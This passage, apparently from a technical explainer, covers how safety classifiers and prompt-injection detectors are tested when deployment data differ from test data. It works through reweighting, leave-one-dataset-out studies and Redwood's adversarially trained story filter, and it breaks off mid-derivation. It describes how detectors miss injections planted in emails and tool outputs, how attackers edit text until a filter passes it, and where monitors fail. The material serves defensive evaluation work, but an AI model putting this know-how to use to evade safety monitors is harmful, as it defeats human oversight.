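# Building test sets for safety classifiers when deployment data differ from validation data

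## What a test score tells you about a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input or output as harmful or harmless, so that a larger system can block it, escalate it to a person or log it. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the chatbot's replies. Security teams can run them on the records of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a mail client or a web browser.

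Before release, a developer measures the classifier on a test set, which consists of labelled items not used in training. The test set is usually a random sample of the same data the training items came from. A classifier can label nearly all of that sample correctly and still fail in deployment, because the items there are different. In safety work the difference is rarely accidental, because attackers search for inputs the classifier misses, policies change, and other models often select which items reach the classifier.

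### Error rates, prevalence and precision

Most safety classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. At a given threshold, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and recall is one minus the FNR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, notes that for classifiers placed around language models, a high FNR exposes users to unsafe content and a high FPR blocks a lot of safe content. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but raises the FNR, so either rate means little without the other.

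The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes called AUROC) does not depend on a classification threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is easy to confuse with the FPR because both concern false alarms, but the FPR is the share of harmless content that is flagged. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about 1 in 10 pieces of content it removed, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all pieces of content produced, were removed in error. The first figure is one minus precision. The second is close to an FPR if nearly all content is harmless, which seems a safe assumption. Both describe Meta's enforcement as a whole, not a single classifier. By the first half of 2026,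 according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Neither figure gives the FNR, because a platform that removed only the most blatant posts could reach very high precision and still leave most violations up.

What links precision to the two error rates is prevalence, the share of harmful items in a given stream of data. With π for prevalence,

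precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 items with a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 1%. Most developers would be pleased with those error rates.

| Prevalence | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 of 10,000 | 900 of 90,000 | about 92% |
| 1% | 980 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | about 50% |
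| 0.1% | 98 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | about 10 of 10 | about 1,000 of 99,990 | about 1% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but at 10% prevalence almost every flagged item is harmful, while at 0.1% ten flags out of eleven are false. Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, does not reveal this problem. At 0.1% prevalence this classifier is 99.0% accurate, and a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) explains that when most records are harmless, the many correct negatives keep accuracy high even if the classifier misses much of the risk.

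The lower rows of the table are realistic for some harms. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Test sets have much higher rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that search an agent's tool calls for signs of compromise. In the test sets that held both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the items. One of the team's own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on prevalence.

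That detector also shows a limit of the formula, which treats the FPR as a fixed property of the classifier. The FPR is an average over the harmless items in the test set, so it depends on the mix of those items. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that closely resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was therefore 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

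### What can differ between test and deployment

The test items come from a distribution P, and the items in deployment come from a distribution Q. A random held-out split estimates the classifier's error on P. It also estimates the error on Q if P and Q are the same, but Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, expect them to differ in most cases of practical interest. Measuring the error on Q directly requires labels for deployment data, which may be scarce, late or impossible to get.

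Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes the basic kinds by which part of the relation between items and labels stays the same.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. This happens constantly in content moderation. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes how users adopt coded language and pick new targets. A classifier trained on last year's insults misses the new ones. The coded insults were always harmful under the policy, but the test set contained few or none of them. Such a change can be hard to notice because the overall statistics of the text may barely move while misses accumulate in a small subset of it.

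Prior probability shift is a change in prevalence alone. Suppose an organised campaign triples the number of abusive comments under a news story, but abusive and harmless comments each look the same as before. The FNR and FPR measured on the test set still apply, but precision rises and the classifier misses more harmful comments.

Concept shift is a change in what counts as harmful, so the same post can get a different label under a new policy. *Case as Judge* (2026), a study of moderation under changing policies, includes a set of 50,000 posts in which a policy change alters the labels of 10,000. A classifier that reproduces the old labels perfectly would mislabel one in five of these posts under the new policy, even though the posts are the same. Policies also change in practice, as when Meta rolled back its hate speech rules in 2025, which Engadget described in *Facebook sees rise in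 violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

In practice these shifts often occur together, and one can be mistaken for another. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributes the rise largely to better reviewer training and a changed review process, which affect how reviewers label the samples used to measure prevalence. If Meta is right, much of the apparent shift in prevalence was a change in labelling.

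### Reweighting a test score

If P and Q differ in a known way, a tester can sometimes compute the error on Q from test items drawn from P. Write p(x) and q(x) for how often item x occurs under each, and let the loss be 1 when the classifier is wrong about x and 0 when it is right. Then

error on Q = average over P of [ loss(x) × q(x)/p(x) ].

This holds because averaging over P means multiplying each term by p(x) and summing, so the p(x) cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of loss(x) × q(x), which is the error on Q. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the item's importance weight. An item that is five times as common in deployment as in the test data counts five times. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) proves the result for errors on held-out data, including plain counts of right and wrong answers. The proof assumes that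 the correct labels do not depend on which distribution an item came from, and that the ratio is known and finite.

A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose 95% of the items in P are easy for a classifier, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are hard, with an error rate of 40%. The average error rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.5%. Now suppose an upstream model passes on every hard item but only a tenth of the easy ones. Of every 100 original items, 5 hard ones and 9.5 easy ones reach the classifier. Hard items now make up about 34% of its input, and its error rate on that input is about 14%.

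The identity gives the same answer from the original test set. Each easy item gets a weight of about 0.69 and each hard item a weight of about 6.9, and the weighted average of the losses is 14%. If the upstream model had passed a random tenth of all items, neither the mix nor the error would have changed. The error rises because the upstream model and the classifier are less accurate on the same items, which is a reasonable assumption for two models built from similar data, but still an assumption. *Beyond Benchmarks*, an abstract for an ICLR industry talk, attributes failures in online safety and content moderation to a long tail of special cases like the hard 5% here, on tasks that standard benchmarks suggest are largely solved.

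Weighting makes the estimate noisier. With 2,000 test items from P, the standard error of the plain 2.5% figure is about a third of a percentage point. For the weighted 14% figure it is about 2.2 points, because nearly all of the estimate depends on the hundred or so hard items, each counted almost seven times. *Stratified Learning* (2021) reviews how weighting can remove bias but greatly increase variance, especially when some weights are large. In practice, the tester also has to estimate the ratio.

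The more serious limit is that the identity holds only if every item that can occur under Q can also occur under P (the support of P covers the support of Q). Suppose a tenth of deployment traffic is requests written in a cipher, the test data contain none, and the classifier errs on 60% of these requests and 2% of everything else. The true error rate in deployment is 7.8%, but the weighted average over P is 1.8%, or 2% if the tester rescales the weights to average one. No weights based on input frequencies can correct this, because the test set contains no ciphered requests to weight.

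In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved that when Q includes items outside the support of P, the weighted figure always underestimates the loss on Q if the loss is strictly positive everywhere. If the loss is a plain count of errors, the figure misses the errors made outside the support of P, so it is correct only if the classifier makes none there. They also note that the standard statistical tests for a shift cannot tell whether the support has changed. Their remedy, designed for training, splits a small labelled sample from Q into items that P covers and items that it does not. It uses weighting to estimate the loss on the first group and computes the loss on the second directly. The same split would also work for a test score, but it requires labelled items from the region P does not cover.

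Prevalence shift is the easy case for weighting because it needs only two weights, one for harmful items and one for harmless ones. To go from 10% to 0.1% prevalence, every harmful item is multiplied by 0.01 and every harmless one by 1.11, which gives the precision in the table's third row. The support condition still applies, so the test set must contain both kinds of item. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports on a rule that detects economic announcements from sudden moves in futures prices. On the central bank's own meeting dates, where every window contained an announcement, the rule's precision was 100%. On a broader set of dates, where about one window in ten contained one, precision was 18%. The rule fired on an estimated 36% of windows without an announcement, and the meeting dates could not have revealed this because they included no such windows.

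Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift. If the inputs are as common as before and only their labels have changed, every ratio q(x)/p(x) equals one, and the weighted score is the same as the old score. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports results for both kinds of shift in a system that may decline to decide. After a prevalence shift cut its precision to 75%, exact reweighting brought it back to 93.5%, though the system then decided only 46% of cases. After a change in labels, reweighting by input frequency could not help because the frequencies had not changed. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped when the change was mild, though the system then decided about half as many cases. When the change was more severe, the recalibrated system declined every case.

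### Three ways another model selects the items

There are three arrangements in which another model affects what a classifier is judged on, and each needs a different correction. The easy-and-hard example, with its upstream model, is one of them.

In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute decides which items reach a second stage that uses more. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier like this, but the design is much older than language models. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes a face detector with 38 stages, the first of which discarded about half of all non-faces and kept nearly all the faces. Viola and Jones noted that the examples that pass the first stage are harder than typical ones, so later stages have a higher FPR at the same detection rate. A cascade's overall detection rate and FPR are the products of its stages' rates, each measured on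 the items that reach that stage. For example, ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces that reach them would together keep about 90% of faces and six non-faces in a million. Multiplying rates from separate tests on random data is correct only if the stages' errors are unrelated.

If the test data cover the traffic that enters the first stage, they also cover everything that reaches the second, because it all comes from that traffic. A tester can therefore run a random sample of the traffic through the real first stage and keep the items it passes on. The resulting score describes the second stage alone. Harmful items that the first stage wrongly discards never reach the second, so they count only toward the false negative rate (FNR) of the whole cascade.

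A different problem arises when a language model writes drafts and the system resamples until the classifier accepts one. Every harmful text that gets through is a false negative, so the useful measure is the share of accepted texts that are harmful. For the earlier classifier, with an FNR of 2% and an FPR of 1%, that share is about 0.2% if 10% of drafts are harmful. If a particular prompt makes 99.9% of drafts harmful, the share rises to 95%, and the system needs about 48 drafts on average to get one accepted. The FNR is 2% in both cases. A single harmful draft has only a 2% chance of being accepted, but resampling repeats that chance until the classifier accepts either a harmful draft or one of the rare harmless ones. If the generator also learns from the classifier's decisions, it may start to produce kinds of text that are absent from the test set, and then weighting the test examples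 cannot recover the error rate.

In the third arrangement, deployment is unchanged and a model picks the test items. A developer might collect the items that an existing detector flagged, or use adversarial filtering, which removes the items that a chosen model (the adversary model) classifies easily. A collection gathered by a detector includes its false positives and omits whatever it missed. On the broader set of dates, 487 of the 596 detections that Huang and colleagues checked matched no official announcement, and the list of detections alone could not have shown which. Adversarial filtering has a different bias, because an item's difficulty depends on the model. If a test set contains only items that one model got wrong, that model scores zero whatever its error rate in use, and the set may be fairly easy for another model.

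How well a tester can correct a score for the way test items were selected depends on whether the selection was recorded. Suppose the builder of a test set keeps every item that is hard for the classifier in the earlier example and a random tenth of the easy ones. The classifier's error on this set is about 14%. That is the correct error rate for a second stage behind the upstream model described above, but it is nearly six times too high for a classifier that sees the whole stream. Counting each easy item ten times brings the estimate back to 2.5%. If the builder had discarded all the easy items, the measured error would be 40%, and weighting could not correct it because there would be no easy items to weight.

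## Prompt-attack detectors tested on datasets they never saw

Reweighting a test score requires some knowledge of the deployment data. Developers of prompt-attack detectors often have none before release, so they must train and test on public datasets. Some of these contain jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a language model's safety training. Others contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material such as an email or web page so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user. The attacks that arrive after release may look unlike any in the public datasets. A tester can simulate this by evaluating the detector on a dataset left entirely out of training.

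Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation holds out each dataset in turn. With 17 datasets, the tester trains 17 classifiers, each on 16 datasets, and tests each classifier on the remaining one. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together and splits them into five parts. The tester trains a classifier on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts.

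### Cross-validation against LODO

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two methods on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations and convert it into a probability. For LODO, Fomin merged two datasets built on the same password game, which left 17.

With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources as the training data. Under LODO it was 0.912, which means the chance that the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The drop in AUC was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Cross-validation results did not predict these differences. The smallest Qwen model scored slightly higher than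 Llama in cross-validation (0.998 against 0.996) but much lower under LODO (0.829 against 0.912).

Six datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison for each source. These are the results for Llama:

| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, LODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks and injections | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
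| qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | business emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | manipulated context | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | instruction overrides and similar | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The losses range from 1.2 to 25.4 points and seem hard to predict from the same-source column. They also depend on the language model. When InjecAgent, a set of injections placed in tool responses, was left out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

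Part of the loss arises because the scores are not on a common scale. The overall LODO figure pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on jayavibhav, but the accuracies above all use 0.5. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a different detector, includes LODO among its checks and applies one threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks, so its results include this kind of error. Better thresholds would not recover the whole loss, because the LODO probe's AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was only 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of instructions planted in emails, tables and code.

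Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and the paper appeared at an ICLR workshop rather than in the main conference. The drop under LODO is still fairly easy to trust, because it concerns Fomin's own probes, the datasets are public and the code is released. The comparisons with other companies' products need more care. Fomin claims in the introduction that the probes beat Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections (those planted in material the agent reads) at equal false positive rates. But in the appendix, at a false positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 catches 37.3% of these injections and the probe catches 20.5%.

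### How a probe can learn the source instead of the attack

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. These 11 datasets supply 61% of the prompts. In them, any feature that identifies the source also predicts the label, so a classifier can learn to use it. If all the Enron emails are harmless, for example, their layout predicts the label as well as anything in their content. In cross-validation, the test prompts come from the same sources, so the layout still predicts the correct label.

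On these 17 datasets, a classifier that recognised only which dataset each prompt came from and guessed that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time. The source dataset is also easy to recognise from a prompt's activations. A classifier Fomin trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets.

When the tester leaves a dataset out of training, the probe doesn't learn which label goes with that dataset's layout, or may learn the wrong one from other datasets. Without Enron, most of the email-like text in training comes from BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, and LLMail, which consists entirely of attacks sent by email. This is probably why the probe flags 17.4% of ordinary business emails when trained without Enron, compared with 0.8% when trained with it.

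To find which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large number of features of which only a few are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept. A linear probe on these features has a coefficient w_j for feature j, and w_j(−i) is the same coefficient after retraining without dataset i. The coefficient retention is

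r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j.

A made-up example with three datasets and two features shows how it works.

| Training data | Coefficient, "email header" | Ratio | Coefficient, "ignore your instructions" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.0 | | 1.5 | |
| Without A | 1.8 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 0.93 |
| Without B | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| Without C | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

The email-header feature has a retention of 0.10 because almost all of its weight comes from dataset B. The other feature has a retention of 0.87. A negative retention would mean that the coefficient changes sign when some dataset is left out.

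Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. Moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama share from 14% to 56%. Low retention also does not prove that a feature is spurious. Suppose a feature responds to requests for a secret password, and only one dataset contains such requests. Leaving that dataset out would reduce the feature's coefficient to almost nothing, even though asking for the password is the attack.

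The evidence that the shortcuts cause the drop under LODO is weak. Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Other features may carry the same information, in which case removing a few would not help.

The gap also appears when knowing which dataset a prompt came from does not reveal its label. Leaving out BIPIA, which is nearly all malicious, Fomin reports a weighted gap of 12.5 points on the five other datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. This figure is approximate, because the appendix gives a range of 3.4 to 22.2 points for these datasets, while the table above has values outside that range for safeguard (1.2) and jayavibhav (25.4). Half of jayavibhav's prompts are harmless, so a classifier cannot label them all correctly just by recognising the dataset. It may instead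 learn differences between the dataset's attacks and its harmless prompts, such as their templates, that might not hold in other data.

Fomin tried seven standard fixes, which changed the overall LODO score by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Giving small datasets more weight lowered the score slightly, as did balancing the attack categories. Balancing the two labels had no effect. Training the probe against a second classifier that predicts the source raised the score by 0.4 points, but the results varied a lot between datasets and runs. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma produced the largest gain, 0.7 points.

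The most informative failure was an attempt to remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the source. This raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, for an overall loss of 1.75. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information about the source and information about attacks seem to partly overlap, which is plausible when an attack is an instruction in a place where only data should be. If so, any method that simply deletes the source information will also delete some of the attack information.

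### Guardrails on newly written prompts

LODO requires retraining, so an outsider cannot apply it to a guardrail that a company has trained on undisclosed data. The outsider can write new prompts instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared how ten publicly available guardrail models performed on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and on 145 prompts written for the study.

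Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly (49 of 145, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 42%). The drop of 57.2 points, with an interval of roughly 49 to 65, is too large to be due to the small sample.

Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public prompts labelled "refuse" but only 29% to 36% of the new ones, based on the reported totals. The exact figure depends on how it did on the ten new prompts labelled "allow". The mix of prompts therefore can't fully explain its drop in accuracy, though it could have contributed. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are labelled "allow", against 500 of the 1,300 public ones, so a guardrail that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if its error rates stayed the same.

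IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% on the public prompts to 49.7% on the new ones, which Young describes as the best generalisation of the group. The interval for the 6.5-point difference runs from about −2 to 15, so there may have been no drop, but the starting score was also low. By the same calculation, this guardrail caught about half of the "refuse" prompts in both sets, and it failed to pass 34% of the harmless prompts overall. It was also one of two models that sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. A developer who chose a guardrail by the size of its drop would pick this one over Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which fell by 37.9 points but scored much higher on the public prompts (84.8%) and only slightly lower on the new ones (46.9%).

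Young suggests that the guardrails' developers may have trained on the public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in style. Many present a request as academic research or corporate security work, while the public ones tend to be openly harmful. Young wrote the new prompts, using attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. The confidence intervals cover only random variation from sampling such prompts, and do not extend to new attacks in general.

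### When the left-out dataset defines harm differently

Expert annotators labelled the 145 prompts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), which shows that they applied the same standard, but the guardrails' developers may have used a different one. In one published example, from a category of social engineering attacks, a customer asks for a late refund because their grandmother has died. In another, a user asks how ransomware encrypts files, for a thesis. The eight attack categories add up to 135 prompts, the same number that were labelled "refuse", so both examples were presumably labelled that way. A guardrail built to catch dangerous content could reasonably let both through. Some unknown part of the drop is therefore due to a change in the definition of harm (concept shift) rather than a failure to recognise it.

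The same objection applies to LODO. In cross-validation, a probe can learn to detect which dataset a prompt came from and label it by that dataset's definition of an attack. When that dataset is left out, the probe is trained only on the other datasets' definitions, and every label that differs from the held-out dataset's counts as an error. LODO can therefore understate how well a classifier would do under its developer's own policy.

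BIPIA, the largest dataset in Fomin's collection, is the clearest case. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested released detectors on BIPIA but dropped the categories in which the planted text asks for something ordinary, such as recommending a book, because a guard is "arguably right to score low" on them. These are attacks under a security definition, because someone other than the user is giving the agent instructions, but not under a definition based on harmful content.

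Differences in how attacks are defined probably explain some of the gap, but not most of it. Under LODO, the probe on Llama was right on 63.1% of BIPIA and 81.8% of all prompts. Removing BIPIA from the average raises the overall figure only to about 85%. The false alarms on Enron are even harder to explain by definitions, because no plausible policy treats 17% of ordinary business emails as attacks. The developer of a particular classifier could settle the matter by relabelling a random sample of the left-out prompts under the intended policy and scoring the classifier again.

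LODO can also overestimate accuracy on unseen datasets. When Fomin left out HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a similar set called AdvBench stayed in training. Leaving out both at once reduced accuracy on the pair from 71.1% to 44.6%. Exact duplicates across the collection's harmless datasets also make up 10.5% of prompts, so a probe may be tested on harmless prompts that it saw in training.

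In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) avoided judgements about harm by labelling tool outputs mechanically. AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls in a clean environment, planted attacks in it, and ran the calls again. Any output that changed counted as injected, whatever the planted text asked for.

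At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. It did well on BIPIA because its published training data include 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The training data contain none of the attack texts from BIPIA's official test half, but that half comes from the same generator and uses the same kinds of document. Holding out some of a dataset's attacks is therefore a much weaker test than holding out the whole dataset.

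PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's attacks inside the tool outputs of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. The second figure rests on only nine attacks, but familiarity with the wording did not help much. The Horizon-Labs detector, which performed best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections inside documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its training sources and found none of the benchmarks' attacks. This fits the idea that the form of the training inputs matters more than the particular attacks in them.

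The ranking of all 15 detectors by recall on BIPIA had almost no relation to their ranking by recall on AgentDojo (Kendall's τ of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). Rankings by FPR on harmless tool outputs were much more similar between the two agent benchmarks (τ of 0.67). False alarms may therefore be easier to predict than misses from a borrowed test set, provided it contains the right kind of input.

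In BIPIA, detectors most often missed injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and the others caught at most 20%. How serious these misses are depends on whether the developer counts any instruction from an outsider as an attack, or only harmful content.

### Asking the model to classify before the probe reads it

A later paper from the same company, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), made some progress on the classifier itself. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to the user's message, telling the language model to begin its response by stating whether the input was malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this suffix, and the system then discards the suffix before the model writes its reply. They tested this method under LODO on 13 benchmarks and three language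 models. The benchmarks do not include BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail or Enron, so the results provide little evidence about agents that read emails and tool outputs.

Nine of the benchmarks contain malicious prompts, but some of those contain no harmless ones, so AUC can't be computed on them alone. David and Fomin therefore ranked each benchmark's malicious prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts. Adding the suffix raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, and AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was usually largest where the probe had been weakest. The suffix also improved probes that combine activations from the whole prompt, a design Google developed for its Gemini models.

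Surprisingly, the labels in the suffix hardly affected the ranking. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with neither label explained, raised the AUC on Llama by 3.6 points, while an instruction to read the message carefully did not raise it. Asking the model to classify seems to make its activations easier to separate, whatever the classes are called. David and Fomin do not know why, and they do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

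The suffix labels mattered much more at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 1%, the malicious-or-benign suffix raised average recall on Llama from 31% to 51%, while the A-or-B suffix lowered it by about 8 points, although the two had nearly the same AUC. Even with the better suffix, the probe missed about half of the attacks on average, from 6% on AdvBench to about 70% on deepset and jayavibhav.

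## A story filter that passed random tests but not deliberate attack

People wrote the attacks in a held-out dataset for other systems, but someone attacking a particular classifier can watch its score and keep editing the text until the classifier fails. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, tested four versions of a story classifier on about 100,000 random items and against paid attackers. The versions showed no clear difference on the random items, but attackers took twice as long to break the last version as the first.

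In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. They used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe because ordinary people could recognise them and small models could mostly handle them.

### The task and the filter

The system receives three sentences of a story and must add a fourth that introduces no new injury to a person or animal. An injury is anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death count too. The new sentence also fails if it reveals that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected.

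GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model that Redwood trained further on fan fiction, drafts the fourth sentence. The classifier, a much smaller DeBERTa-v3-large model, scores each draft between 0 and 1. The system keeps drafting until a score falls below the threshold, and outputs nothing if it rejects 100 drafts in a row.

The classifier flagged any draft to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. Redwood chose this threshold because it was the lowest that did not noticeably harm the writing. Raters preferred filtered completions to unfiltered ones 49% to 50% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The false positive rate (FPR) was about 25%, which would be unacceptable in most chatbots, but a story generator can try another draft. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the filter's reliability to its strict thresholds and leave open whether such thresholds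 would work for other kinds of text.

### Three rounds of adversarial training

Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and adding them to its training data. Redwood started with a baseline classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of a prompt and a completion. About 10% contained an injury, compared with 2.4% of random snippets, because Redwood had used handwritten rules to search for likely injuries. One rule matched "sliced" near a weapon and away from any food.

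In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored below 0.05. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and Redwood kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. Labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases in the training set, so most were not classifier errors. In the third round, contractors edited existing injurious snippets with a tool that suggested replacement words and highlighted the words that most influenced the score.

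The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training snippets. After each round, Redwood trained a new classifier on all the snippets added so far, plus enough of the original ones to keep the total at 166,210. Any difference between the four classifiers should therefore come from the kind of data, not the amount.

### Two or three misses in 2,447 injuries

For the random test, Redwood collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries. They contained 2,447 injuries. The classifier from the first round missed three of them and the other three classifiers missed two each.

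Two misses in 2,447 is a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.08%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.30%. A classifier at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of missing two or more injuries, and one at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of missing two or fewer. Three misses would give nearly the same interval, about 0.03% to 0.36%. A classifier with a true FNR of 0.02% has a 7% chance of missing exactly two of these injuries, and one with a true FNR of 0.2% has a 9% chance.

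Testing all four classifiers on the same snippets makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but there were very few misses to compare. The baseline and the final classifier both missed one snippet, and each missed one that the other caught. To reliably detect a fall in the FNR from 0.08% to 0.04% (80% power at the 5% significance level), Redwood Research would have needed roughly 60,000 snippets with injuries, which would have meant labelling about 2.4 million random snippets. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 snippets at about $10,000, so this test would have cost around $800,000.

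Label errors also matter at such low rates, because changing one label would halve the baseline's measured FNR. Two people labelled each test snippet and disagreed on 391 (0.39%), which is 16% of the number of injuries and more than a hundred times the number of misses. The four classifiers missed four distinct snippets between them, and the researchers judged only one of these to be clearly injurious. In another, a character hears that he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean that he had been hurt or just drunk.

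### Why the share of accepted test items is the wrong failure rate

As with the earlier system that resamples its drafts, the useful measure is the share of finished stories in which the new sentence contains an injury. An obvious estimate is the share of accepted test snippets that are injurious, which for the baseline is 2 in about 72,700, or 2.8 in 100,000.

The test set contains one draft per prompt, while the deployed system keeps drafting until it accepts one. If the filter rejects nearly all of a prompt's drafts, that prompt will rarely appear among the accepted test items, but it will usually still produce a finished story in deployment. If accepted drafts for those prompts are also the most often injurious, the simple share of injurious drafts among accepted test items will underestimate the rate in deployment.

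Suppose there are only two prompts, a picnic and a sword fight, and users choose each equally often. The classifier accepts 90% of the picnic drafts, and none of those accepted drafts contains an injury. It accepts 10% of the sword-fight drafts, and 1% of those accepted drafts contain an injury. Each prompt ends up with one accepted draft, so the true failure rate is the average of 0% and 1%, or 0.5%.

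Now take a test set with 10,000 random drafts for each prompt.

| Prompt | Accepted | Accepted and injurious | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 9,000 | 0 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Sword fight | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Both | 10,000 | 10 | | 20,000 | 100 |

The unweighted share is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. Weighting each accepted item by one over its prompt's acceptance rate gives 100 in 20,000, the correct 0.5%.

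In general, let p_accept(x) be the share of drafts for prompt x that the classifier accepts, and let r(x) be the share of those accepted drafts that are injurious. A random draft for x is both accepted and injurious with probability p_accept(x) × r(x). Multiplying by the weight w(x) = 1/p_accept(x) leaves r(x), and averaging r(x) over prompts gives the failure rate of the filtered system. The estimator is

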